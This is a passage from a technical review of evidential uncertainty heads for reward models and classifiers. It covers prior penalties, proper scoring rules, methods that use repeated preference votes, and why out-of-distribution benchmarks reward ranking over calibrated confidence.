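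It applies widely because several well-known methods minimize the same objective. Researchers had derived one from variational inference, as Hong and colleagues did, another from a general theory of belief updating, and a third from a direct comparison with hand-picked Dirichlet targets. Shen and colleagues showed that the three are equivalent when the weights match. One of these methods, Posterior Networks, computes its evidence by multiplying the number of training examples by an estimate of how common similar inputs are. Its loss still has the fixed target, even though its architecture appears to count data.

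Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers on training sets of different sizes and measured the average epistemic uncertainty on held-out images. Their measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing the true class probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the next label. As the training sets grew, the classifiers became more accurate, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The same happened on artificial two-dimensional data. In a second experiment they varied λ, and the reported aleatoric uncertainty changed even though the labels did not.

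Their default λ was 0.0001. With ten classes, that sets a target concentration of 10,010 for images like those in the training set, no matter how few of them the network has seen.

Tuning the penalty weight λ does not solve the problem. Bengs and colleagues had argued that the penalty fails when λ is too large or too small, so a value in between might still have worked. Shen and colleagues found an error in two of the proofs, which took the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be zero instead of minus infinity. With the error corrected, λ = 0 leads to complete certainty regardless of the amount of data, and every positive λ leaves some uncertainty that no amount of data removes.

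These experiments used image classifiers and artificial points, not reward models. But ICRM's loss has the same form, so a similar test on preference data would be informative and take little compute. One could train the reward model once on 1,000 comparisons and once on 50,000, then compare the concentrations on new pairs.

### A schedule that raises confidence by design

A fixed λ gives a fixed concentration, but a developer can make λ fall as evidence accumulates. With n votes on every pair, a weight of 1/n would reproduce the Bayesian update exactly. ICRM's schedule is similar, but it divides λ by N, the number of demonstrations in the prompt, so the optimal concentration becomes 2 + N/λ. At λ = 0.1, the optimal concentration is 12 with one demonstration, 22 with two, 42 with four, 82 with eight and 162 with sixteen, the most used in training.

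Each demonstration therefore adds as much certainty as ten votes on the pair being scored. Yet the demonstrations come from other prompts, and Hong and colleagues treat them as evidence about a common standard of judgment, not as votes on that pair. Sixteen examples of polite and rude emails might reveal a lot about which of two other emails a user would prefer, but very little about which of two computer programs. If the examples contradict one another, they might reveal little about either. The formula gives 162 in all of these cases, however relevant or consistent the examples are.

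The model's accuracy does not follow the schedule closely. Hong and colleagues tested ICRM on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in chat, safety, code and math. Average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, but it was 67.6% with eight and 67.4% with sixteen, even though the optimal concentration in training doubles between those two settings. The schedule is also the same for safety and code, but with sixteen demonstrations the model chose correctly on 92.4% of safety pairs and 54.3% of code pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%.

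The weight λ(N) acts only during training. In the finished model, the concentration τ can rise with the number of demonstrations N only if the head has learned to output higher values for longer prompts. The training schedule alone could produce this pattern, so a graph of τ rising with N wouldn't by itself show that the model becomes more confident because it has more evidence.

### What the ablation measured

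To test whether the penalty improves calibration, Hong and colleagues also trained four versions of the model on the same data. One used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with demonstrations. The other three used the ICRM loss, one with no penalty, one with a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, and one with the scheduled weight.

The test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmful responses. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction r of the demonstrations, varying r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured the share of held-out pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. The calibration error is the average gap between that share and r.

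| Version | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| No prior penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed weight | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Weight λ/N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The penalty clearly helped. At 32 demonstrations, the scheduled penalty cut the error from 0.25 to 0.10, while switching from a single probability to a Beta distribution without the penalty made little difference. The schedule mattered less. The fixed weight did better than the scheduled one at four demonstrations and almost as well at sixteen, and its error also fell as demonstrations were added to the prompt.

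However, this error does not measure the concentration. Whether the model follows the reversed preference depends only on which response has the higher utility, so multiplying every τ by a thousand would leave the table unchanged. The error does not measure the size of μ either. If 30% of the demonstrations were reversed and the model followed the reversed preference on 30% of the pairs, its error at that setting would be zero even if it were 99.9% certain each time.

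A low error may also be the wrong goal. If 70% of the demonstrations point one way, a model that always picks the likelier response would follow the majority on every pair. Its average error would be about 0.18, worse than ICRM's 0.10. A coin flip would get 0.27, close to the results of the two versions without a penalty. The measure rewards a model for changing its choices gradually as the demonstrations change, which is useful for steering but is not the same as having calibrated probabilities.

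A second test, which also counted only choices, used moral dilemmas, with demonstrations from the safety data. The error fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64, and at each number of demonstrations it was lower than the error of a language model prompted to act as a judge.

The paper's direct evidence about τ is a set of training curves at three values of λ. Versions with a smaller λ reached a higher mean and concentration late in training, as the formula predicts. Hong and colleagues also multiply the utility by a confidence term in a reward for reinforcement learning, but they don't compare τ with the model's errors or the amount of training data. The ablation is good evidence that a prior penalty makes a reward model's choices easier to steer, but it doesn't establish whether τ is a meaningful measure of confidence.

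### When the penalty skips the observed label

The 2018 evidential loss of Sensoy and colleagues restrains confidence less. Before computing the divergence on an example, it resets the parameter of the labeled outcome to 1. If the label is A and the head outputs Beta(a, b), the penalty applies to Beta(1, b), so a can grow without increasing the penalty.

With two outcomes, the penalty's effect depends on which labels the developer keeps. If the votes on a pair are split and all of them are kept, votes for B penalize evidence for A and votes for A penalize evidence for B, so both amounts of evidence stay finite. Many developers keep only the majority verdict. In that case, no example penalizes evidence for the winner, and the loss has no finite optimum.

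Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, identify this gap as a cause of inflated evidence. Their method, VI-EDL, applies the penalty to all classes. It also replaces the final linear layer with one that measures the angle between the image's features and a learned reference direction for each class. A linear layer outputs more evidence when the features are larger, even if they resemble no class. The angle doesn't depend on the features' size, so using it caps the evidence, but training also adjusts the layer's scale, which can move the cap.

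The problem was severe on medical images. Tang and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and tested whether they reported more uncertainty about scans of abdominal organs. The standard evidential network had an AUROC of 15%, where guessing would score 50%. This means that in about 85% of random pairs of an organ scan and a blood cell image, it reported less uncertainty about the organ scan. VI-EDL had an AUROC of 77%.

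It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the penalty. The table combines their main results and ablation for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. The last three columns give the AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | House numbers | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential loss | 82.0 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
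| No penalty, linear layer | 66.9 | 33.3 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Penalty on all classes only | 73.9 | 82.5 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Angle-based layer only | 80.3 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| Both | 92.3 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 |

On its own, the penalty on all classes was far better than no penalty, but it beat the standard loss on only one of the three sets of unfamiliar images. The combination did best on all three. It was also much more accurate at ordinary classification, so some of its advantage may come from better features. In the experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues improved their scores by dropping the partial penalty. The two results are compatible if a partial penalty is worse than both a full penalty and none, but neither group compared all three under the same conditions.

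Even the complete penalty does not make confidence depend on the amount of training data. VI-EDL uses squared error, for which Shen and colleagues' theorem gives a different fixed target. With two outcomes, this target is a bell curve centered on p and cut off at 0 and 1, with a variance of λ/4 before the cut. A Beta distribution can only approximate this curve, but λ again determines its width. Tang and colleagues tested VI-EDL on unfamiliar images, noisy photographs and driving scenes in rain and fog, but did not vary the size of the training set.

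### Priors that count real votes

The parameters of a Beta distribution can fairly be called counts if they come from counting outcomes. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) count them this way in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, where they train simulated agents from preferences between paths. In their simplest version, each short stretch of a path has its own Beta distribution for the probability that it beats an average stretch. A win adds one to the first parameter and a loss adds one to the second. The method then uses this distribution as the prior when estimating the stretch's reward.

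In one grid world with 5,000 comparisons, 90% of stretches appeared in eleven or fewer comparisons, some in only one, but one stretch appeared in 1,277. If both parameters start at 1, the concentration ranges from 3 to 1,279 regardless of the loss function's settings. With equal wins and losses, the standard deviation would be about 0.25 at the lowest concentration and 0.014 at the highest.

Counting gives a win over a poor path the same weight as a win over an excellent one, so the total measures how often people compared a stretch, not how informative the comparisons were. It also requires the same item to appear repeatedly, which is realistic in a small grid but not with language model responses, which are rarely identical.

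For larger problems, Xu and colleagues therefore train a network to output the two Beta parameters, with a penalty toward Beta(1, 1) at a weight of 0.1. Whether the learned concentration reflects the number of comparisons depends on how training applies that penalty. With an ordinary log loss and one penalty per comparison, as in ICRM, the best concentration is 12 whether a stretch has one comparison or 1,277. With one penalty per stretch, however many comparisons it has, the concentration would rise with the count. Xu and colleagues argue that networks can detect when people have compared similar paths more often, but they do not check the learned concentrations against the counts.

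Their experiments do suggest that the learned prior contains something useful. When they replaced it with a uniform prior in two simulated robot tasks, the robots spent more time in a region with unpredictable movement. The average rose from 21.8 to 44.4 time steps for a four-legged robot and from 113.6 to 252.4 for a swimming one. But the uniform prior removed the learned means along with the learned concentrations, so either could account for the difference.

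They also fine-tuned two language models on 10,000 comparisons from the SafeRLHF data and reported fewer harmful answers than with standard training. They had selected data in which safe responses outnumbered harmful ones, so caution about rare responses was likely to reduce harm whether or not the reported uncertainty was accurate.

A developer could use the prior to include real votes in a reward model like ICRM. Hong and colleagues mention that α₀ and β₀ could be set separately for each pair that has several annotations, but they consider such data hard to collect and use the uniform prior throughout. If α₀ were one plus the votes for A and β₀ were one plus the votes for B, the optimal concentration at a weight of 0.1 would be 22 for a pair with ten votes and 112 for a pair with a hundred.

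That would make the reported confidence more honest for pairs people have already judged, but a reward model is meant to score new ones. For those, the head would output roughly the average concentration over similar training pairs, which reflects how many votes the developer paid for on each pair. If every training pair had ten votes, the head would learn a concentration of 22 for all of them, whether it had trained on fifty similar pairs or fifty thousand.

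## Can single preference labels ever teach a head how sure to be?

A single vote cannot show whether a head's concentration is right, because the probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on the mean. This limit applies to any loss function that compares each report with one vote. Two independent votes on the same pair contain information about the concentration, and several training methods use it.

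### Losses that reward accurate probabilities

For an ordinary probability, a good loss function is enough. A loss is proper if a forecaster who reports their true belief gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines the terms. Squared error is strictly proper. If 70% of people prefer A and the model reports r, its expected squared error is

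0.21 + (r − 0.7)²,

which is lowest only at r = 0.7. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4r, so a model would do best by reporting 100%.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) connects the two parts of such a loss to the two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.21 is aleatoric, and the rest comes from the model's imperfect knowledge. But only the sum can be measured from votes, so an average loss of 0.25 could come from a perfect prediction of 50% on an evenly split pair or from a prediction of 90% on a 70–30 pair.

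### Why one vote cannot test the concentration

An uncertainty head reports a whole distribution, so it would need a loss that is strictly proper for distributions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argued in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no such loss seems to exist.

In their setting, a forecaster's belief about the share of people who prefer A is a distribution with mean μ. The forecaster reports a distribution R, which may differ from that belief, and a loss compares R with one vote. The loss rewards honesty if its expected value under the forecaster's belief is lowest when R equals that belief.

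Let L(R, A) be the loss after a vote for A and L(R, B) the loss after a vote for B. The forecaster expects a vote for A with probability μ, so the expected loss is

μ · L(R, A) + (1 − μ) · L(R, B).

This formula depends on the belief only through its mean. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) have the same mean, so two forecasters who hold these beliefs have the same expected loss for every possible report. If Beta(2, 2) is the single best report for the first forecaster, it is also the single best report for the second, even though it understates the second's certainty. So no loss on single votes can be strictly proper, whatever its formula and whatever network produces the report.

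For a given mean, any loss either leaves the concentration unconstrained or pushes it toward values unrelated to the evidence. Log loss on the mean does the first, while expected squared error and prior penalties do the second.

Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, which rules out even losses that are merely proper if they meet either of two conditions. They admit that these conditions do not cover every case. One condition covers continuous losses for which, after a vote for A, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when it gives A a higher mean probability. With two outcomes, the squared error of the mean meets this condition but is still proper, because an honest report always achieves the lowest expected loss, tied with every other report that has the same mean. The theorem is therefore too broad, but the argument against strictly proper losses does not depend on it.

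Tests that use single votes have the same weakness. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same reported distribution, the frequency of the outcome matches that distribution's mean. A model would fail this test if, for example, it reported a mean of 70% for many pairs, but 60% of votes favored A where the reported spread was wide and 80% where it was narrow. But Hoarau proves that in a model that passes, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. A head with a calibrated mean would pass whether it reported a concentration of 1,000 for every pair or 2 for every pair.

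### Many votes on one coin

Having many votes in a training set might make up for how little information each one carries. In an earlier paper, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined the simplest case, repeated tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. They set two requirements for a loss. First, the expected uncertainty must never rise as tosses accumulate, and must fall at some point. Second, the reported distribution must shrink in the limit to a single point at the true bias.

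Averaging an ordinary loss over the reported distribution fails the first requirement, because a single point is the best report no matter how many tosses there have been. Adding a prior penalty fails the second, because some uncertainty remains at every positive λ, as Shen and colleagues showed. A developer could lower λ as tosses accumulate, but Bengs and colleagues point out that the uncertainty would then follow a schedule set from outside.

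They also simulated tosses of a fair coin and searched for the report with the lowest loss, using squared error and several values of λ. The table gives the average entropy of that report in bits. A uniform distribution has 9.97 bits, and each one-bit drop roughly halves the distribution's width.

| Tosses | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.53 | 8.19 | 9.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.87 | 6.43 | 8.19 |
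| 10,000 | 3.44 | 4.94 | 6.53 |
| 100,000 | 1.58 | 3.22 | 4.87 |

The distributions narrow as tosses accumulate. Ten times as many tosses have almost the same effect as a λ ten times smaller, and usually make the distribution about three times narrower. This pattern fits a penalty applied once to the whole data set, like a Bayesian prior. The loss the paper analyzes instead adds a penalty for every toss, which would keep the width about constant. The simulation is therefore good evidence that λ sets the scale of the reported uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty stops shrinking.

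The width also barely changed with the coin's bias. With λ = 1 and 10,000 tosses, the entropy was 4.94 for the fair coin and 4.85 for a coin with a 5% chance of heads. A Bayesian estimate would be less than half as wide for the biased coin as for the fair one.

### Single votes on many pairs

Preference data usually consist of single votes on many different pairs, but they still contain evidence about how uncertain a fitted probability is. A developer can train the same model on different samples of the same size and measure how much its predictions change. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) use this variation as a standard for uncertainty heads. They call the distribution of predictions across repeated training sets the reference distribution, and argue that a faithful head should come close to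 it in a single pass.

They tested this with artificial data. Each input was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label rose from 50% to 90% and fell back to 50% across that range. They approximated the reference distribution by training a small ordinary network on each of 100 resampled training sets. They then trained networks with a Beta head on a single set of 100, 500 or 1,000 labels.

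With expected log loss and no penalty, the head's 95% intervals almost vanished. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference intervals, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where the network had no training data. Jürgens and colleagues also tried other λ values from 0.001 to 0.5, and none clearly removed the difference.

In a second experiment, they trained the networks 40 times on the same 1,000 labels and changed only the random starting weights. With expected log loss, the two Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With log loss on the mean, the parameters varied widely from run to run. This second loss ignores the concentration, so the data cannot identify it.

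A prior penalty reduces this variation without adding evidence. Jürgens and colleagues compare it to a budget, because λ fixes the total uncertainty the head can spread over the training examples. Their theorem about penalties proves less than their experiments suggest. It shows that some value of λ gives the wrong distribution for some input, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could work for a particular data set.

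The reference distribution depends on the network's design, the loss and the optimizer, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true uncertainty. Its width also doesn't reflect any error that all the retrained networks share. If 100 networks all fail to distinguish two kinds of pair, they may all give nearly the same wrong probability.

### Two votes on the same pair

Repeated votes can expose such shared errors. Let p be the true share of people who prefer A on a pair, and suppose that p varies across similar pairs according to a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration τ. One vote favors A with probability μ. Two independent votes both favor A with probability p², which averages

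E[p²] = μ² + Var(p) = μ² + μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

The table shows the possible outcomes at a mean of 0.7.

| Concentration τ | A single vote for A | Both votes for A | One vote each | Both votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| No upper limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

A loss that scores both votes together can therefore reward the right concentration. One such loss is −log of the probability that the head assigns to the two votes in order. If the true shares vary with τ = 2, a head that reports this distribution has an average loss of 1.17, compared with 1.22 for a head that reports exactly 70% for every pair. If the true share is 70% for every pair, the first head's loss rises to 1.27 and the second's stays at 1.22. Scoring the votes separately and adding the losses would not reward the right concentration, because each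 term would again depend only on the mean of the true shares.

The two votes must come from separate judgments. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model trained on two copies of one label can estimate only the total uncertainty. If the mean is 70%, both copies would favor A 70% of the time. The estimated variance would then be 0.21, which corresponds to τ = 0, the widest distribution possible with that mean.

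High concentrations also take a lot of data to verify. Let y be 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. If the mean is known, the average of (y₁ − μ)(y₂ − μ) over many pairs estimates the variance of p. The expected estimate is two standard errors above zero at about 4(τ + 1)² pairs, which is 36 pairs at τ = 2, 1,764 at τ = 20 and more than 160,000 at τ = 200.

### What the spread measures

The variance in this calculation is across a group of pairs, because each pair has only one true share. Bengs and colleagues saw this as a fundamental obstacle. To learn a distribution over p, a model would need to observe several values of p for the same input, and there is only one. They concluded that a model can learn epistemic uncertainty only with a prior. Methods that use repeated labels avoid the obstacle by measuring how p varies among inputs the model treats alike.

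*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and assigns a group of scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. The data look the same in both cases if each scan has one doctor's opinion, but with two opinions per scan, doctors would disagree on half of the scans in the first case and none in the second.

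A reward model can fail in the same way. It might predict 70% both for pairs on which everyone prefers A and for pairs on which only 40% do, because its features don't capture the difference. If the two types are equally common, the prediction is calibrated but 30 percentage points off on every pair. Better features would reduce these errors, and so would more data if it helped the model learn the distinction.

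On this interpretation, Beta(7, 3) means that the true shares of similar pairs vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points, whether or not anyone collected ten votes. Because this spread doesn't measure the amount of evidence, a small model could still have a large spread after a million comparisons, and a head that reported it would be correct.

### Training a model to predict pairs of labels

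Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned the idea into a training method. The model predicts one label, then sees it and predicts a second, independent label for the same input. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbor's answer. Someone who already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from looking. The estimated variance for a label y is

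V = P(y) · [P(second label is y, given that the first is y) − P(y)].

In the example with τ = 2, a first vote for A raises the probability that the second vote is also for A from 0.7 to 0.8. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is the variance of the Beta distribution.

If the model is calibrated on pairs of labels, V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities among inputs with the same prediction. The gap then exceeds √(V/β) for at most a fraction β of those inputs. This bound is loose because it holds for a distribution of any shape. If V is the variance of Beta(700, 300), at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within about 6.5 percentage points of the prediction, compared with about 3 points for the 95% Beta interval. If V is 0.07, the 95% bound is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1.

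Calibration on pairs is a strong assumption, so Johnson and colleagues also offer a correction for yes-or-no labels that does not require this assumption. It uses a held-out set with two labels per input to determine how much to widen the intervals. Their illustration used a million held-out inputs. Both guarantees apply only to new inputs from the same source as the data.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small photographs. All methods trained on two random labels per image, but the standard methods treated the two labels as separate examples. A harder version of the task added extra classes and scrambled the center of each image. The table compares the variance each method estimated with its actual squared error, summed over classes.

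| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential loss | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, standard trunk | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP trunk | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

With SNGP, a network design intended to improve uncertainty estimates, pair prediction's estimates came within 4% of its actual error on both tasks. The evidential network's error was eight times its reported variance on the original task. On the harder task, it reported less uncertainty, and its error was 13 times its reported variance. Part of that gap comes from poor predictions, since its accuracy on the original task was 88.5%, compared with 93.6% and 94.9% for the pair predictors. Johnson and colleagues also tuned every method to predict labels well, so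 tuning for accurate uncertainty might have helped the evidential network.

Models trained on pair prediction sometimes overfitted and produced negative variance estimates, which are impossible for a calibrated model, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for negative estimates.

Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to text. A language model with 19 million parameters learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a given digit is even. They compared the probability the model gave each statement before and after it had seen that statement once. A large increase suggested that the statement was false. Filtering by this comparison left a share of false statements similar to or smaller than that left by filtering by the statement's probability or by agreement among sampled answers. In rare cases the ratio of the two probabilities took impossible values,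 some above 10,000, mostly after malformed statements.

Foglia and colleagues extended pair prediction to numerical outputs, which could suit reward models that learn from ratings. The covariance between two independent ratings then measures how much the true average rating varies among inputs that the model treats alike.

### More than two votes

Two votes per pair determine the mean and variance of the true shares, but not the shape of their distribution. The mean and variance are enough to set both parameters of a Beta distribution, but the shares may not follow one. In the earlier example, half the pairs had a share of 100% and half had a share of 40%. A Beta distribution with a mean of 70% and a concentration of about 1.3 matches the mean and variance of those shares but has a very different shape.

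Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the method to k labels per input. They call a model higher-order calibrated if each distribution it reports matches the true spread of probabilities among the inputs that receive it. With k labels, a developer can check the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. For yes-or-no labels, a model that passes this check perfectly is within 1/√k of full higher-order calibration, on a distance scale from 0 to 2. For such a model, the distance is at most 0.5 with four labels and at most 0.1 with a hundred. Two labels are enough to split the variance of a label into disagreement and ignorance.

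One of their methods takes a trained model and groups inputs by its predictions. It then collects k labels for each input in a sample from each group and reports the observed spread as the distribution for the whole group. They tried this on CIFAR-10H with an ordinary image classifier and up to 100 groups. The estimates of annotator disagreement became more accurate as k increased, with a significant gain beyond two labels. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people still recognized easily, while those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

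A developer could apply this method to an existing reward model without retraining it. But if the groups depend only on the predicted preference, every pair with a predicted preference of 70% gets the same spread, so the spread cannot show which of those pairs a human should check. Finer groups could show this, but each group needs its own sample of repeated votes.

### Preference data with repeated votes

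Some public preference datasets already contain repeated votes. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five, and each dataset has roughly 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so a developer must compare the ratings to get a preference.

Four votes on a pair form six combinations of two, so, ignoring ties, MultiPref provides about as much information for the variance test above as 60,000 pairs with two votes each. If all its pairs had the same mean and formed one group, the test could distinguish concentrations up to about 120 from an unlimited one. With ten equal groups, the limit would be just under 40. The data are easily sufficient to detect the error if a head reports a concentration of 1,000 when the right value is 10, but not to confirm that 1,000 is right.

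The votes must also be independent for a given pair. If annotators confer or one person votes twice, the extra agreement looks like variation between pairs, and the head learns a concentration that is too low.

Johnson, Foglia, Ahdritz and their colleagues tested their methods on images, synthetic text, simulated navigation and physical measurements, so the methods' accuracy on human preferences remains unknown. Collecting repeated votes also means covering fewer pairs, since 10,000 votes can cover 10,000 pairs once or 5,000 pairs twice. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to balance more labels per input against more inputs.

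## Why do these heads often look useful in tests?

Evidential heads often do well in published tests because most of these tests check only whether the head ranks uncertain cases above certain ones. A head can pass by reacting to unfamiliar inputs or repeating information already in the mean, even if its concentration doesn't correspond to any amount of evidence.

### The case for the heads

The most common test mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checks whether the head assigns more uncertainty to the unfamiliar ones. The table shows results that Liu and colleagues compiled for networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with scores for the other methods taken from earlier papers or computed from released models. The scores are again areas under the precision–recall curve. Images are ranked either by the highest predicted probability, which depends only on the mean, or by the concentration.

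| Method | House numbers, by top probability | House numbers, by concentration | CIFAR-100, by top probability | CIFAR-100, by concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 51.4 | – | 45.6 | – |
| 2018 evidential loss | 78.9 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| R-EDL | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Generalized Evidential Deep Learning | 89.3 | 92.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

Dropout, an older method, runs a network many times with random parts switched off. The 2018 evidential loss beat it by 27 points on house numbers and 39 on CIFAR-100, with a fraction of the computation. That is an advantage for developers who want a warning about strange inputs without much extra computation.

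Good test results are weaker evidence that the concentration is useful. With the 2018 loss and R-EDL, ranking by concentration was at most 0.3 points better than ranking by the top probability. This is unsurprising, since a sharp mean requires a high concentration in these designs. With Liu and colleagues' method, ranking by concentration was about three points better on one set of images and about three points worse on the other, with standard deviations across runs as high as six points.

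Some tests don't use the concentration. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) trained networks on five images per class of CIFAR-100 and raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.633 to 0.882. The paper describes this as better epistemic uncertainty, but its uncertainty score is one minus the top predicted probability.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which converts a trained model's outputs into Dirichlet parameters, concedes that its benefits are "largely empirical rather than theoretical." It also reports that rescaling the ordinary outputs by a single number is often enough, and suggests that this may reflect a limitation of evidential training. It argues that consistent improvements across datasets and architectures are what practical use requires. This argument is reasonable if the developer needs a ranking, but it doesn't justify reading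 the parameters as counts.

### Different tests reward different scores

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, worked out the ideal score for each of the usual tests. For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, it is the ratio

p_ood(x)/p_id(x),

which compares how common an input x is among the unfamiliar examples and among the familiar ones. The ratio doesn't depend on the model's predictions or its errors. A reward model trained on English chat might judge a simple question in Japanese correctly, and a perfect detector would still flag it. The same detector would pass a familiar kind of English question that the model always gets wrong.

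A second test, selective prediction, lets the model abstain on its most uncertain cases and measures the error on the rest. The ideal uncertainty score for this test is the total expected error, which includes disagreement among annotators. A perfect prediction on a contested pair therefore ranks the same as a poor prediction on a clearer pair if their expected errors are equal.

Paplhám and colleagues define regret as the part of the error that a perfect model would avoid, and argue that common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate it. They prove that if a developer wants to limit both the total error and the regret on the cases the model keeps, the best score for choosing those cases is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part.

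Measuring regret requires the true vote shares, so the study used datasets in which several people labeled each example. On CIFAR-10H, it compared fourteen methods on out-of-distribution detection, active learning (choosing which inputs to label next) and regret. Some methods ranked near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. Each test's ranking was stable across random seeds, so chance does not explain the differences.

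Even within one test, the result depends on which unfamiliar data is used. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* points out that AUROC depends on how the inputs change as well as on the quality of the uncertainty measure. House numbers look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles, but new kinds of animal may not.

The good results on small images also may not carry over to harder problems. *probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, trained a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. It measured detection of unfamiliar images by AUROC, averaged over three runs separately for images close to the training data and far from it. The 2018 evidential method and Posterior Networks were among the worst, and they had also done poorly at selective prediction. An ensemble of separately trained networks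 clearly beat a single ordinary network at detection.

### Evidential heads as energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues explain the successes by comparing evidential heads to existing energy-based out-of-distribution detectors. Such a detector takes a classifier's outputs before they become probabilities, exponentiates them and adds them up. The energy is minus the logarithm of that sum. Training lowers the energy on familiar inputs and raises it on examples of unfamiliar ones, and the detector flags any input whose energy is too high.

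For an evidential network, the corresponding sum is the concentration, so the energy is

E(x) = −log τ(x).

The penalty toward a prior sets a fixed target for the concentration τ on familiar inputs, as the earlier theorem shows. With two outcomes and λ = 0.0001, the target is 10,002, an energy of about −9.2. An input with no evidence has a concentration of 2 and an energy of about −0.7. On this account, 10,002 is a detector setting unrelated to votes, and it gives familiar inputs a low energy so that others stand out.

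Experiments by Shen and colleagues support this reading. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller values of λ generally gave better detection. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes the target for the evidence a thousand times larger without adding any data. A developer who chose λ by this benchmark would therefore tend to pick the head with the most inflated evidence.

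The details of the evidential theory also made little difference. Networks trained with log loss and with squared error were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and flagging misclassified ones. Adding unfamiliar data to the training, or estimating how common each input is, brought no clear advantage. Shen and colleagues found that the first technique was sensitive to the network's architecture and that the second could fail even when the features had only a moderate number of dimensions. Heads trained to imitate a collection of separate networks did better on both tests, especially on CIFAR-100.

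Energy-based detectors train on unfamiliar examples, but most evidential methods don't, so no term in their loss lowers the concentration on such inputs. The concentration often falls anyway, likely because training strengthens the features that signal a known class, and an unfamiliar image activates those features less. This drop isn't guaranteed, however. The standard evidential network that Tang and colleagues trained on blood cells usually assigned more evidence to organ scans than to blood cells.

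In *GEM-FI*, Mohammed, Daneshfar and Lió try to close this gap by having the network learn an energy from its features and use it to suppress the evidence when an input has little support. They treat the energy as a separate signal that corrects the evidence, which fits Shen and colleagues' account well.

### A good ranking with the wrong scale

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If one head reports standard deviations of 0.14 on familiar pairs and 0.25 on unfamiliar ones, and another reports 0.0014 and 0.0025, both have a perfect AUROC. Jürgens and colleagues make the same point about active learning, detecting unfamiliar inputs and resisting adversarial attacks, all of which need only relative uncertainty.

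The robot simulator's uncertainty estimates ranked its errors well but were far too small. Singh also compared the disagreement between the simulator's five heads with its errors 100 steps ahead. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. But when the spread between the heads was used as the standard deviation, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated bell curve.

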